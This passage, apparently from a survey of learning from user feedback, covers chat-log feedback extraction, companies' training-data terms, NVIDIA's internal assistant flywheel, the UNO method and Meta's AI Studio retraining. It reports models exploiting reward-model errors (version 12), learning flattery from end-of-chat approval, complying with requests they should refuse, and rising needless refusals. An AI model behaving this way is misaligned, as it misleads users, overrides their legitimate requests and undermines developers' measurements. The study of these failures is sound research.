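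Respondents were not typical of the public. Over three quarters were under 35, 63% were men, and 21% worked or had worked in AI or a related field. Daily users were more likely to use the thumbs buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, though both associations were weak. Seventy-eight respondents reported using none of the three features, most commonly because they didn't know about them.

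The survey cannot show what share of ChatGPT users give feedback, because Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly through AI forums and screened paid participants with questions about whether they had submitted feedback. Respondents may also have overstated how often they gave it. Just over half of those who used the thumbs buttons said they did so at least every second time they used ChatGPT. That seems too high compared with logs from other products, even allowing for the many turns in one session. Users rated 0.6% of turns in Google's coding chat and about 4.5% of messages in BlenderBot 3.

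### Extracting feedback from ordinary conversation

Because few people press feedback buttons, researchers have looked for feedback in what users type. Two public collections of conversations made this possible. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from a website where people try out and compare chatbots. WildChat contains conversations between OpenAI's models and people who got free access in return for sharing their logs.

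Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted the feedback users give in conversation into five types: rephrasing, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praise. They read 223 LMSYS conversations by hand and found 101 instances of feedback in 77 of them. Only nine of the instances were praise. They then used Mixtral, an open language model, to search the whole collection and extracted 173,859 examples. On the hand-labelled conversations, 43% of what Mixtral flagged was correct, and it found 58% of the real instances.

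Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,400 examples of replies that had drawn praise. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the result to the original model 78% of the time. But the original had no chat training, so almost any conversations would have helped. A model trained on randomly chosen chats instead was preferred to the original 75% of the time. With two other automatic judges, the advantage of training on praised replies was 4 and 6 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from learning to chat, and selecting by praise seems to have added a little.

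*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made more use of what users wrote. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat and found that 26.5% were renewed attempts that included some feedback, while 1.25% were praise. For each renewed attempt, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rewrote the disappointing reply in light of the user's message. Training then made the rewrite more probable relative to the original. The researchers also summarised each user's tastes from their past conversations and gave the model this summary during training.

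A second method covered requests that had drawn no reaction. The model generated 64 replies to each, and a reward model given the user's summary picked the best and worst as a training pair.

In the evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model read a user's earlier conversations and judged whether that user would prefer Llama's reply or ChatGPT's original one. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on the rewrites. A control model trained on rewrites made without seeing the feedback won 46.3%, so the feedback accounted for about 6 of the 20 points gained. On two standard benchmarks of general requests, the two trained models differed by about one point or less.

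The gains also depended on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded low-quality prompts and any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. Without this check on which feedback to trust, the improvement on the user-based test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. A separate experiment on mathematics raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but its simulated users were more reliable than real ones because they pointed only to steps that human annotators had already marked as wrong.

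### Why the studies disagree

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion from the same two collections in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In examples they read, users praised models for going along with requests the models should have refused, and in LMSYS users encouraged them to go further. Simply promoting praised replies and suppressing criticised ones gave mixed results, and made one of their two models worse on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests.

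They also tested whether the content of complaints helps. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to 20,000 prompts that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or after reading the complaint, and trained smaller models on each set. For Vicuna trained on WildChat data, using the complaint raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86, but lowered the score on WildBench from 28.0 to 23.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows them less closely.

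Whether the judge sees the user's complaint explains much of the dispute. A reward model compared new replies written with and without the complaint. It preferred the reply written with the complaint 19% of the time when it saw only the user's first request, and 48% of the time when it also saw the complaint. If a user asks for a chart and then complains that the vertical axis has no label, they wanted a labelled axis, but a judge who sees only the first request has less reason to prefer a chart with one.

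In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that earlier tests underrated feedback because automatic judges miss the improvements. A model judged that about 48% of real user complaints should apply to anyone asking the same question, and the researchers used 1,000 of these. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 70% of replies without seeing the complaint and in 89% after seeing it. For Qwen3-8B, a small model, the figures were 26% and 53%. Where only the reply written with feedback fixed the problem, a stronger Gemini model acting as judge preferred that reply in just 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's, with ties counted as failures.

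The argument is persuasive for errors with a definite answer. The researchers also planted errors in good replies, such as a database command without the condition that limits what it deletes. Human annotators largely agreed with the automatic check of whether a reply had fixed these planted errors, but agreement was weak on real complaints (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The check also measures whether the new reply addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read it. The researchers revised replies without training any model, so it is unknown whether such training would make a model better for the next user.

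Some of the disagreement is about what counts as feedback. In WildChat, *WildReward* finds explicit negative feedback in 17% of follow-up messages. Jin and colleagues count clarifications and refinements as feedback, so their figures imply a higher share, about 36%. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the first follow-ups. A broad definition yields more data, but more of it comes from people who just wanted something else next.

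The studies give good evidence that a complaint helps a model repair the reply that provoked it, and that complaints show what a particular person likes. There is much weaker evidence that training on complaints improves answers for everyone, and any such improvement depends on filtering out the bad complaints.

### Comparing the signals

The table compares the signals on four properties that matter for training. The last column is a judgement of how directly each signal depends on the output being correct.

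| Signal | Delay | Volume | Main source of bias | Closeness to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or emoji | Seconds | Under 5% of replies in the products above | Strong feelings and frequent users | Low: records satisfaction |
| Regenerating | Seconds | Depends on the task | People who want variety | Low |
| Copying or clicking a link | Seconds to minutes | Higher than ratings where the task calls for it | Tasks that need no copying leave no trace | Low to moderate |
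| Keeping or undoing an edit | Seconds at first, days if checked again | Almost every edit | Unread edits and changed plans | Moderate if the code has since run |
| Rephrasing | One message | Common in long conversations | Vague first requests | Low to moderate |
| Written correction | One message | A minority of follow-ups | Personal taste and confident mistakes | Highest, if the user knows the subject |
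| Returning | Days to months | One result per user per period | Habit, employers and finished projects | Lowest |

The fastest and most plentiful signals are rarely the ones that track correctness most closely. Even the best signals depend on what the user perceives. As Nam and colleagues note, a programmer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand and pleased with a plausible one that contains a subtle error. Studying the reaction more carefully won't reveal that error, because the user hasn't noticed it.

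*Learning through Discernment* (2026) handles ambiguous reactions by splitting the interpretation into two steps. A model first determines whether the user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. If it is, the model scores the attempt from 0 for wrong to 100 for exactly right. This keeps a change of subject from counting as a rejection. However, the reactions that pass the first step come disproportionately from users who state their opinions plainly, so the cleaner signal may also be less representative.

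## From product log to training set

Even a clear complaint needs more work before it can be used for training. When an employee asked NVIDIA's internal assistant how many vacation days the company gives in Canada, the assistant replied that it didn't have enough information, and the employee pressed thumbs down. The log recorded the failure but not its cause or the right answer. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA worked through 495 such complaints, of which only 36 supplied a correction for training. A company with outside users must first settle whether it may use the conversation at all.

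### Which conversations companies may train on

Companies' terms differ mainly in who has to act. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts may become training data unless the user opts out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) sets the same default for Copilot's personal plans. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) ties training to a setting called Keep Activity, while Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) requires each user to choose whether to allow training. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on what people in the EU ask its assistant and on adults' public posts, unless they objected.

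Business customers get more protection, and so do most developers who use a model through an API, the interface that lets other software access it. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* distinguish between free and paid use.

| Company | Personal accounts | Business and API use | How long it keeps conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains unless the user opts out | Trains only if the organisation opts in | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
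| Anthropic | Trains if the user allows it | Does not train by default, but may use conversations that users rate | Up to 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise up to 30 days after deletion |
| Google | Trains while Keep Activity is on | Trains on free API use, but not on paid use | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with Keep Activity off |
| GitHub | Trains unless the user opts out | Does not train on Copilot Business or Enterprise | Its announcement gives no period |

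A feedback button can override these settings. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a business user clicks thumbs up or down, the company receives the entire conversation, which it may keep for five years and train on. Administrators can switch the button off. When someone with Keep Activity turned off submits feedback to Google, the company also collects up to 24 hours of their chats.

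Permission to store a conversation is separate from permission to train on it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), even for business customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. It does this to detect misuse that shows only across many requests.

### Changing the terms

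Anthropic gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether it could train on their chats. After that, they could not keep using Claude without choosing. The new terms covered only new or resumed chats. GitHub gave about a month's notice before its new training policy took effect on 24 April 2026, and it preserved earlier opt-outs. The data it collects includes prompts, the suggestions a programmer accepts or modifies, the code around the cursor, and file names. GitHub does not train on code stored in private repositories, but it may train on the code that Copilot processes while someone works in them.

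In Europe, GitHub and Google both rely on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh the company's interests. People have a right to object to this use.

The US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrites its terms to allow AI training on customers' data. AINews, reporting on Anthropic's change, said it was unclear how actively the agency enforces such warnings. Anthropic and GitHub avoided the worst form of this problem by announcing their changes openly and applying them to future use. However, GitHub includes users by default, so it treats those who never read the notice as having consented.

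### What the exclusions leave out

These rules also determine what a model can learn about. Suppose business accounts make up 40% of a coding assistant's use, and half of their work is maintaining old internal systems, compared with a tenth of the work on personal accounts. Maintenance is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26% of all use, but only 10% of the log available for training. If half of the personal users doing maintenance opt out, compared with a fifth of the others, the share falls again:

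$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.8} \approx 6.5\%$$

The developer could give the remaining maintenance examples more weight, but conversations about a hobbyist's old website are a poor substitute for conversations about a bank's payment system. The bank's conversations have no chance of entering the log, which is the same problem Sachdeva and colleagues described for outputs a system never shows.

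Institutions' rules widen the gap. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) approves Copilot for university code only under business or enterprise licences, unless staff turn training off and get written approval. heise online's *Only with opt-out* (2026) reported that GitHub's programme also excludes students and teachers with free Pro accounts. Google applies its paid terms even to free API use in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, so developers there contribute less. Temporary and incognito chats, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic exclude from training, probably contain an unusually high share of health, legal and relationship questions.

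GitHub partly filled the gap by training on interactions from Microsoft's employees. It reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but gives no figures. Microsoft's programmers add professional work to the data, but one software company is not typical of all businesses.

### Removing personal data, and why deletion comes too late

Once a developer has permission, it tries to remove personal details. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID and uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. Even after a chat is separated from an account, its text can still reveal who wrote it, for example if the user mentions being the only vet in a named village.

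Separating a conversation from its user's account can also prevent the user from deleting it. OpenAI deletes a chat within 30 days of the user's request unless it has already de-identified the chat and detached it from the account. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity, because the reviewed copies are no longer connected to an account.

Deletion from the log does nothing to a model that has already learned from the conversation. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that a deleted chat will not enter future training, but remains part of finished models and of training runs already under way. The reason is that training changes the weights in small steps, each of which depends on the steps before it. If a model trains on conversation A and then on conversation B,

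$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta\, g_A(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \eta\, g_B(\theta_1)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the gradients, the directions in which the error on each conversation grows fastest. Without A, the model would have ended at $\theta_0 - \eta\, g_B(\theta_0)$. Undoing A's step gives $\theta_0 - \eta\, g_B(\theta_1)$ instead, which still depends on A because the step for B started from weights that A had changed. If training continues for many thousands of steps, A influences all of them. The sure way to remove that influence is to go back to a checkpoint from before A and train again without it, which is expensive. The developer would also have to remove any synthetic examples it generated from A.

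In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Authorities must judge case by case whether anyone could realistically extract the data or identify people from the model. If a company trained a model unlawfully, they may go as far as ordering the company to erase it.

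### Filtering and sampling

A conversation that passes the privacy checks can still be bad training data. Liu and colleagues found users praising models for going along with requests the models should have refused, so a developer who keeps every praised reply would be training the model to comply with such requests. Safety filters catch some of these conversations. Anthropic may use chats flagged for safety review to train the models that detect misuse, even if the user hasn't given general permission for training.

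Developers also remove near-duplicates, because a question that hundreds of people ask in almost the same words would otherwise dominate the training set. If copies end up in both the training and the test data, the test partly measures memorization.

A random sample of the remaining interactions will include many requests the model already handles well. NVIDIA's engineers found that their system's routing mistakes came from rare kinds of questions for which they had little data, so they set out to collect more examples of them.

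### How NVIDIA diagnosed its complaints

NVIDIA's assistant answers questions for a workforce of over 30,000, and about 800 employees use it in a given week. A router, at first the language model Llama 3.1 70B, sends each question to one of seven specialised components. Later steps rewrite the question as search queries, find documents, rank them and write the answer. The log records what happened at each step, so an engineer can see where an answer went wrong. The router had sent the question about Canada to the component for public-holiday calendars instead of the one for company policies. In another case, the rewriting step expanded "RESS", NVIDIA's Real Estate & Site Services, into "Resource".

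Shukla and colleagues attributed 26 of the 495 complaints to routing. They read 250 complaints and estimated from these that rewriting caused about 16 of the full set. The remaining 453 had other causes, such as failures to find the right document. Company privacy rules restricted the storage of complete questions and answers, which limited the analysis.

To find routing errors for training, the team had a language model judge the router's choices. It flagged 140 of them, of which 32 were real errors, slightly more than the 26 above. By these counts, 77% of its flags were wrong, but the paper reports 77% as the judge's error detection rate.

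The team added the 32 corrections to 729 other examples and removed duplicates, leaving 685. They trained on 60% of these and tested on the rest. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, routed 14% of questions correctly before training and 96% afterwards. It matched the 70B model's accuracy and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26.

Part of this match may be built into the data. There were 729 other examples, the same as the number of answers that employees had rated thumbs up, so those examples were probably labeled with the old router's choices. If so, the old router would automatically score 729/761, or 96%, and a small model could score the same by copying it, mistakes included. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can replace a large one for this job, but weak evidence that the small model learned anything from the complaints.

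For rewriting, the team used even fewer real cases. One was a question about payday in the Netherlands, which the system had turned into a search for American pay dates. The team wrote better queries for cases like this, then gave four of them to a larger model as patterns for producing 5,000 synthetic examples from internal web pages. After training on 80% of these, the 8B model rewrote 77.5% of test questions correctly, compared with 73.8% for the 70B model, and took 1.1 seconds instead of 1.9. The accuracy gap is about 18 questions out of 500. The test questions also came from the same synthetic set, which favours a model trained on that set's style.

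Routing and rewriting together caused 42 of the 495 complaints, so fixing both completely would have removed only about 8% of them. The two changes also cut about a second from the average response time of 12 seconds. Shukla and colleagues do not report whether employees' ratings improved.

### Deciding which feedback to trust

A general chatbot has far more conversations than engineers can read, and usually no record of separate steps to check. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called UNO for this situation.

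A language model first reads the conversations, drops those without usable feedback, and turns the feedback in the rest into rules. In one example, a user who had requested a news report on a brain-recording study asked for an explanation of "ECoG", because lay readers might not know the term. The resulting rule was to explain such technical terms. The model then rewrites its original reply to follow the rules, and the two versions form a preference pair, with the rewrite marked as better.

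UNO next groups conversations with similar requests and rules. For each request, the model guesses what the rules would be without seeing the feedback. The distance between the guessed and actual rules, from 0 to 1, is the "cognitive gap". A large gap may mean that the user knew something the model didn't, or that the feedback was noise, and the model cannot tell which. Wang and colleagues express the risk with Bayes' theorem:

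$$P(\text{noise} \mid \text{small gap}) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{P_H}{P_N}}$$

The share of good feedback is $\alpha$, and $P_H$ and $P_N$ are the probabilities that good and noisy feedback have a small gap. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $P_H = 9P_N$, only 10% of the small-gap feedback is noise. Wang and colleagues assume good and noisy feedback are about equally likely to have a large gap, so the share of noise in large-gap feedback stays close to its overall share, which is half in this example.

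The argument holds only if noise rarely resembles the model's own guesses. That is plausible for stray remarks, but not for corrections from a user who shares the model's misconception. Such a correction would be wrong but still have a small gap, so it would pass.

For each group with an average gap of at most 0.45, UNO trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original model unchanged. It keeps the adapter only if a judge model, given the users' rules, prefers the new replies more than 53% of the time. For the remaining groups, UNO trains an adapter to predict users' criticism. The original model then drafts a reply and revises it using the predicted criticism.

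In the main test, simulated users supplied the feedback. Across four types of task, UNO raised the normalised score of the model Qwen3-8B by 0.8 to 3.9 points and that of phi-4 by 0.8 to 6.1. Two standard methods of training on the same preference pairs did much worse. Each left the model below its untrained score in five of eight comparisons, and in the worst case the score fell from 46.5 to 32.6.

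Most of the protection seems to come from testing the adapters after training. On short requests with long answers, Qwen3-8B scored 74.4 untrained and 77.1 with UNO, but 69.2 when the researchers kept the last version of each adapter. Skipping the gap assessment did not reduce final quality, because the later test still caught the failures. The assessment reduced adapter training by 53% to 78% on three task types, but not on the fourth.

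Wang and colleagues also trained on 1,200 real conversations from WildChat, where UNO again beat the alternatives. The reward model from *WildReward*, which was trained on users' reactions in chat logs, scored the answers. The result suggests that people would like UNO's answers better, but it does not establish that the answers are correct more often.

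## Retraining between releases: Meta's social chat models

Unlike UNO, Meta's loop ran on a live product, and Nie and colleagues report results for all 15 versions of the model. The product, AI Studio, lets people create characters, such as a cooking teacher or a dog that offers affirmations, and chat with them on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. Most messages to these characters have no right answer. Meta aimed to get people to chat more while keeping to its safety rules and each character's description.

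Meta built the first seven versions between January and July 2024, before the public launch announced on 29 July (Meta, 2024). Eight more followed between August 2024 and March 2025, about a month apart. Cursor, by comparison, retrains within hours. Meta has since cut the product back. In January 2026 it said it would pause teenagers' access to the characters (The Independent, *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*). Since August 2026 people have been unable to create or edit characters, though existing ones remain active.

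### From conversations to a new model

Meta trained reward models to score single replies, improved the chat model against those scores, and used engagement to judge the result. Training on engagement directly would have been hard because it is a total for one user over a week, and nobody can tell which of many replies produced it. Nie and colleagues give a different reason, that engagement is not differentiable, meaning that no formula gives its slope with respect to the model's weights. But reinforcement learning doesn't need such a formula, as Cursor's training on key presses shows.

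Meta selected conversations by removing those that failed privacy or safety checks and thinning out near-duplicates. It then adjusted the sample so that no character supplied more than 3% of the conversations and at least 10% of the examples were opening turns, which shape a user's first impression. If one character drew 20% of all traffic, each of its conversations would be about an eighth as likely to enter the sample as a conversation with any other character. The cap keeps the model from specialising in a few popular characters, but the sample no longer mirrors actual use.

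Paid annotators then read the character's description and the conversation so far, and chose the more engaging of two replies. Some chatted with the characters directly. Others gently tried to push a character out of its role, and rewrote the reply if both candidates failed. Meta dropped pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to score replies higher just for being long or full of emojis.

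People disagree a lot about what is engaging. An untrained reward model agreed with a randomly chosen annotator 59% of the time, and training barely changed this (59% to 62%). On pairs where three annotators agreed, training raised the figure from 67% to between 71% and 73%.

Users' own reactions played a smaller part. Separate models predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a thumbs up or "love" emoji, or write a comment. As with InstructGPT, users mostly supplied the situations in which paid workers judged the model's responses.

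Meta used rejection sampling to turn recent user prompts into examples for the model to imitate. For each prompt, a model from a pool writes several replies, the reward model scores them, and the best one enters the training set if its score passes a threshold. The pool included models with 405 billion parameters, which Meta developed alongside the 70-billion-parameter product model but did not deploy because they were less efficient to run. The product model therefore probably learned some of what it knows from larger models instead of from users.

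Meta started from Llama 3.1 70B and used supervised fine-tuning on these examples, mixed with safety data and some of Llama's original training data. It made small corrections with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote new replies at the end of fixed, partly finished conversations. This is simpler than simulating a whole conversation, but it rewards a reply for its immediate appeal, regardless of how it affects the rest of the chat.

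Meta first used an online form of DPO for this stage and later switched to GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt and makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. This method learns almost nothing from a prompt whose replies all get similar scores, so Meta favoured prompts with widely spread scores. Choosing prompts with the lowest average scores worked badly because the reward model scored long conversations lower. Choosing prompts this way over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold.

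Meta's training objective kept a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a penalty that many other recipes have dropped. The reference was a moving average of the initial and later checkpoints, so it followed the model as it changed. The penalty therefore slowed change but put no firm limit on how far the model could eventually drift.

### What the A/B tests found

Each A/B test typically gave the new version to 10% of traffic and compared it with the current version on another 10%, over seven days. Meta measured the breadth and depth of engagement:

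$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{Y}_i, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

For user $i$, $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of days on which they engaged, and $S_i$ is their total engagement over the week, such as the number of messages they sent. $A_i$ is 1 if $S_i$ is above zero and 0 otherwise, so depth is an average over only the people who used the product that week.

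Depth can therefore rise when people leave. If 50 users send 20 messages each and another 50 send 2 each, depth is 11. If half of the light users stop, depth rises to 1,050/75 = 14, a gain of 27%, although nobody is chatting more. Breadth would fall, so a developer has to read the two figures together.

The table gives the change from the previous version and how often the reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old one's. A dagger marks changes whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

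| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model win rate, user traffic | Reward model win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7%† | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1%† | +3.8%† | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5%† | +18.2%† | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9%† | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1%† | +19.4%† | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8%† | +11.2%† | 68.1% | 57.3% |
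| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0%† | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight deployed versions raised both breadth and depth, four of them by clearly more than chance would produce. Nie and colleagues write that seven raised both, but their figures show seven increases on each measure, with breadth slipping in version 8 and depth falling in version 12. That is still a good record, and the new versions caused people to chat more during the test week.

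It is less clear how much of the gain came from learning from users, because new image features might have raised engagement without any flywheel. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, about as much as version 9 gained in total. Version 10 began adding images without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of its gain.

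Version 13's record gain in depth also followed a failure. If Meta compared it with version 12, its gain over version 11 was smaller, about 16% (0.971 × 1.194 ≈ 1.16). If each version's gains lasted beyond its test week, multiplying all eight results gives total gains of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. Nie and colleagues report no direct comparison of version 15 with version 7. They also caution that the models were not the only cause of the product's overall engagement growth.

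A test of the prompts used in reinforcement learning is better evidence for the loop itself. The team trained the same checkpoint once on prompts from the latest model's traffic and once on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the other. The test doesn't show why the recent prompts worked better. Users may have changed what they talked about, or the older conversations may have contained replies in a style that the current model no longer used.

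The logs also helped the team find and fix specific faults. The model often answered Hindi speakers in English, partly because the reward model scored English replies higher. The team collected examples of these failures from live traffic and added preference pairs to correct the reward model, after which the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. The team could define exactly what made a reply better in this case, which is rarely possible when the goal is to make replies more engaging.

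### The price on benchmarks

Version 7, the last before the launch, did worse than Llama 3 70B on all eight standard benchmarks in Nie and colleagues' comparison. The gap was small on school arithmetic (GSM8K) but large on competition mathematics (MATH) and short Python programs (MBPP).

| Benchmark | Llama 3 70B | Version 2 | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.0 | 35.4 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
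| GSM8K | 95.1 | 80.0 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| MBPP | 86.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 55.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 80.5 | 63.4 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6 | 72.3 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7 | 26.5 | 39.3 | 44.2 |

Most of the loss had occurred by version 2, which scored far below Llama. Later versions recovered much of it, even as Meta kept training for engagement, and general knowledge scores ended slightly above where they started. The exception is MBPP, which peaked at 70.0 in version 8 and fell to 55.8 in version 14, the version with the largest gain in breadth. Scores on the other programming benchmark held steady, so the decline may have more to do with the answer format MBPP requires than with programming skill.

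These figures show that a developer can raise engagement while a measurable ability declines, with no sign of the decline in users' behaviour, because few people ask a social chat character to write Python. They don't show that every round of retraining makes the model less capable.

Some other qualities improved. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, as judged by a language model on conversations in which testers mildly challenged the characters. This gain came from targeting the problem directly, since annotators had labelled and corrected such replies. Needless refusals on internal test conversations rose from 19.6% in version 1 to a peak of 29.0% in version 5, then fell to 14.6% by version 15. Nie and colleagues describe safety filters and adversarial testing before each release but give no rates of safety violations,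 so readers cannot tell whether the models also began answering some requests they should have refused.

### How version 12 went wrong

Version 12, released on 25 November 2024, looked like the best model so far according to the reward model used in training. On prompts from user traffic, that reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. A second reward model, which takes both replies as input and did not guide the reinforcement learning, ranked version 12's reply higher 66.8% of the time.

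On internal traffic (conversations by testers, researchers and content specialists), the reward model scored version 12's replies above the old ones only 43.7% of the time. When real users got version 12, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9% (±2.7 points).

Nie and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the reward model. A reward model's score reflects a reply's real appeal plus some error. Training for high scores therefore produces appealing replies, but also replies that the reward model overrates, and stronger optimisation can find more of these overrated replies. Version 12 had learned habits that scored well on one kind of conversation and badly on another. It had not simply memorised good answers, because Meta kept its test prompts separate from its training prompts. The second reward model gave little protection, probably because it had learned from the same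 annotators' choices and shared some of the same errors.

Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on choices up to 18 October 2024 agreed with annotators on 64.4% of October's live-chat comparisons but only 51.0% of November's, where guessing would give 50%. Retraining on the November batch raised the November figure to 62.8%. An outdated reward model may therefore be nearly useless for judging a newer chat model's replies.

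A milder warning came before the launch. For versions 2 to 7, human judges preferred each new version to the last between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, while the reward model scored the new version higher between 53.6% and 57.6% of the time. On average, the new version's lead was about five times as large under the reward model as under human judges. The reward model's win rate was therefore never a good estimate of how much people preferred a new version. The gap doesn't prove that training was already exploiting errors, because inconsistent human judgements also pull a win rate towards 50%.

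The emoji explanation is less convincing. Nie and colleagues associate the failure with a surge in emojis that made replies seem formulaic, but their detailed results show emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies, about the same as in version 11 (15.9%) and less than in version 10 (20.2%).

After version 12, the team decided that the reward model's win rate should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and that a large gap between user and internal traffic should count as a warning. The rule is unusual because developers who follow it distrust a model that scores too well on what they trained it to do. This makes sense if a very high win rate mostly indicates that the model has learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

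The evidence for a limit of 65% in particular is weak. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 respected the limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic and produced the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also exceeded it, at 66.5%, and raised depth by 18.2%. Elsewhere they mention a ceiling of 70%, which fits these results better. The gap in win rate between the two kinds of traffic distinguishes the failed version more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12, about 11 for version 14, and less than 6 in either direction for the others. But there was only one failure, and many different rules would have caught it, so we can't tell which would catch the next one.

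### Why predicted reactions made a poor reward

Users' reactions, unlike annotators' judgments, come from the people the product is for. In a small study, the models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up gave win rates similar to the preference model's. But the team concluded that no model of users' reactions was fit to serve as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, citing version 12 and four biases it had found.

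Users often wait until a task is finished before reacting. If a user asks a character to plan a party and the character asks how many guests are coming, the user answers the question but gives a thumbs up only to the finished plan. A model trained on those reactions learns to score clarifying questions low and long, concrete answers high, so a chatbot trained to maximize those scores would guess the number of guests instead of asking.

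Thumbs up also cluster at the end of conversations, when people say thank you and good night. Replies at that point tend to be flattering, so the reward model learns to associate flattery with approval. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

The balance of positive and negative reactions also differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose the two uses receive equal numbers of reactions, and 90% of reactions to image requests are positive but only 20% of reactions to role-play are. A model that recognises only the type of conversation can then predict 85% of reactions correctly, compared with 55% for one that always guesses "positive", without learning anything about which reply is better. If its predictions were used as a reward, it would either score all replies to a prompt alike or favour replies that steer a role-play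 towards pictures.

Satisfaction with earlier replies also carries over into later ratings. A user who loved the last three replies may give a thumbs up to a dull fourth one. The model that predicts reactions can rely on signs of the user's good mood in the conversation and give too little weight to the reply it is scoring.

Because of these biases, a reaction can be easy to predict and still be a bad training target. The team therefore used predicted reactions only as extra scores for ranking replies in rejection sampling. This limits the damage, because the scores can only affect the choice among replies already written. In reinforcement learning, the chat model can keep changing its replies toward whatever the predictor overrates.

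Users' behaviour still shaped the model through A/B tests. Meta tested new versions and promising changes to the training recipe, with engagement as the main measure of success. If a team keeps the changes that raise engagement and drops the others, the model shifts towards behaviour that makes people chat more, even if no reward signal measures engagement.

### Emojis the reward model could not see

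To test whether the reward model causes a model's stylistic tics, as developers often assume, the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. A reply therefore earned the same reward with or without emojis. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the conversations in the training prompts. A language model tends to continue in the style of earlier turns, so if those contain emojis, its next reply probably will too. In a flywheel, many of those earlier turns came from previous versions of the same model, so a habit can pass from one version to the next through the log without anyone rewarding it.

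Copying helps explain why emojis persisted, but it is a weaker explanation for why they more than doubled during training. Alternatively, the reward model may have favoured cheerful wording, which tends to come with emojis, and so raised emoji use indirectly, even with no emojis in its data. Separating these explanations would take a second run with emojis removed from the prompts as well.

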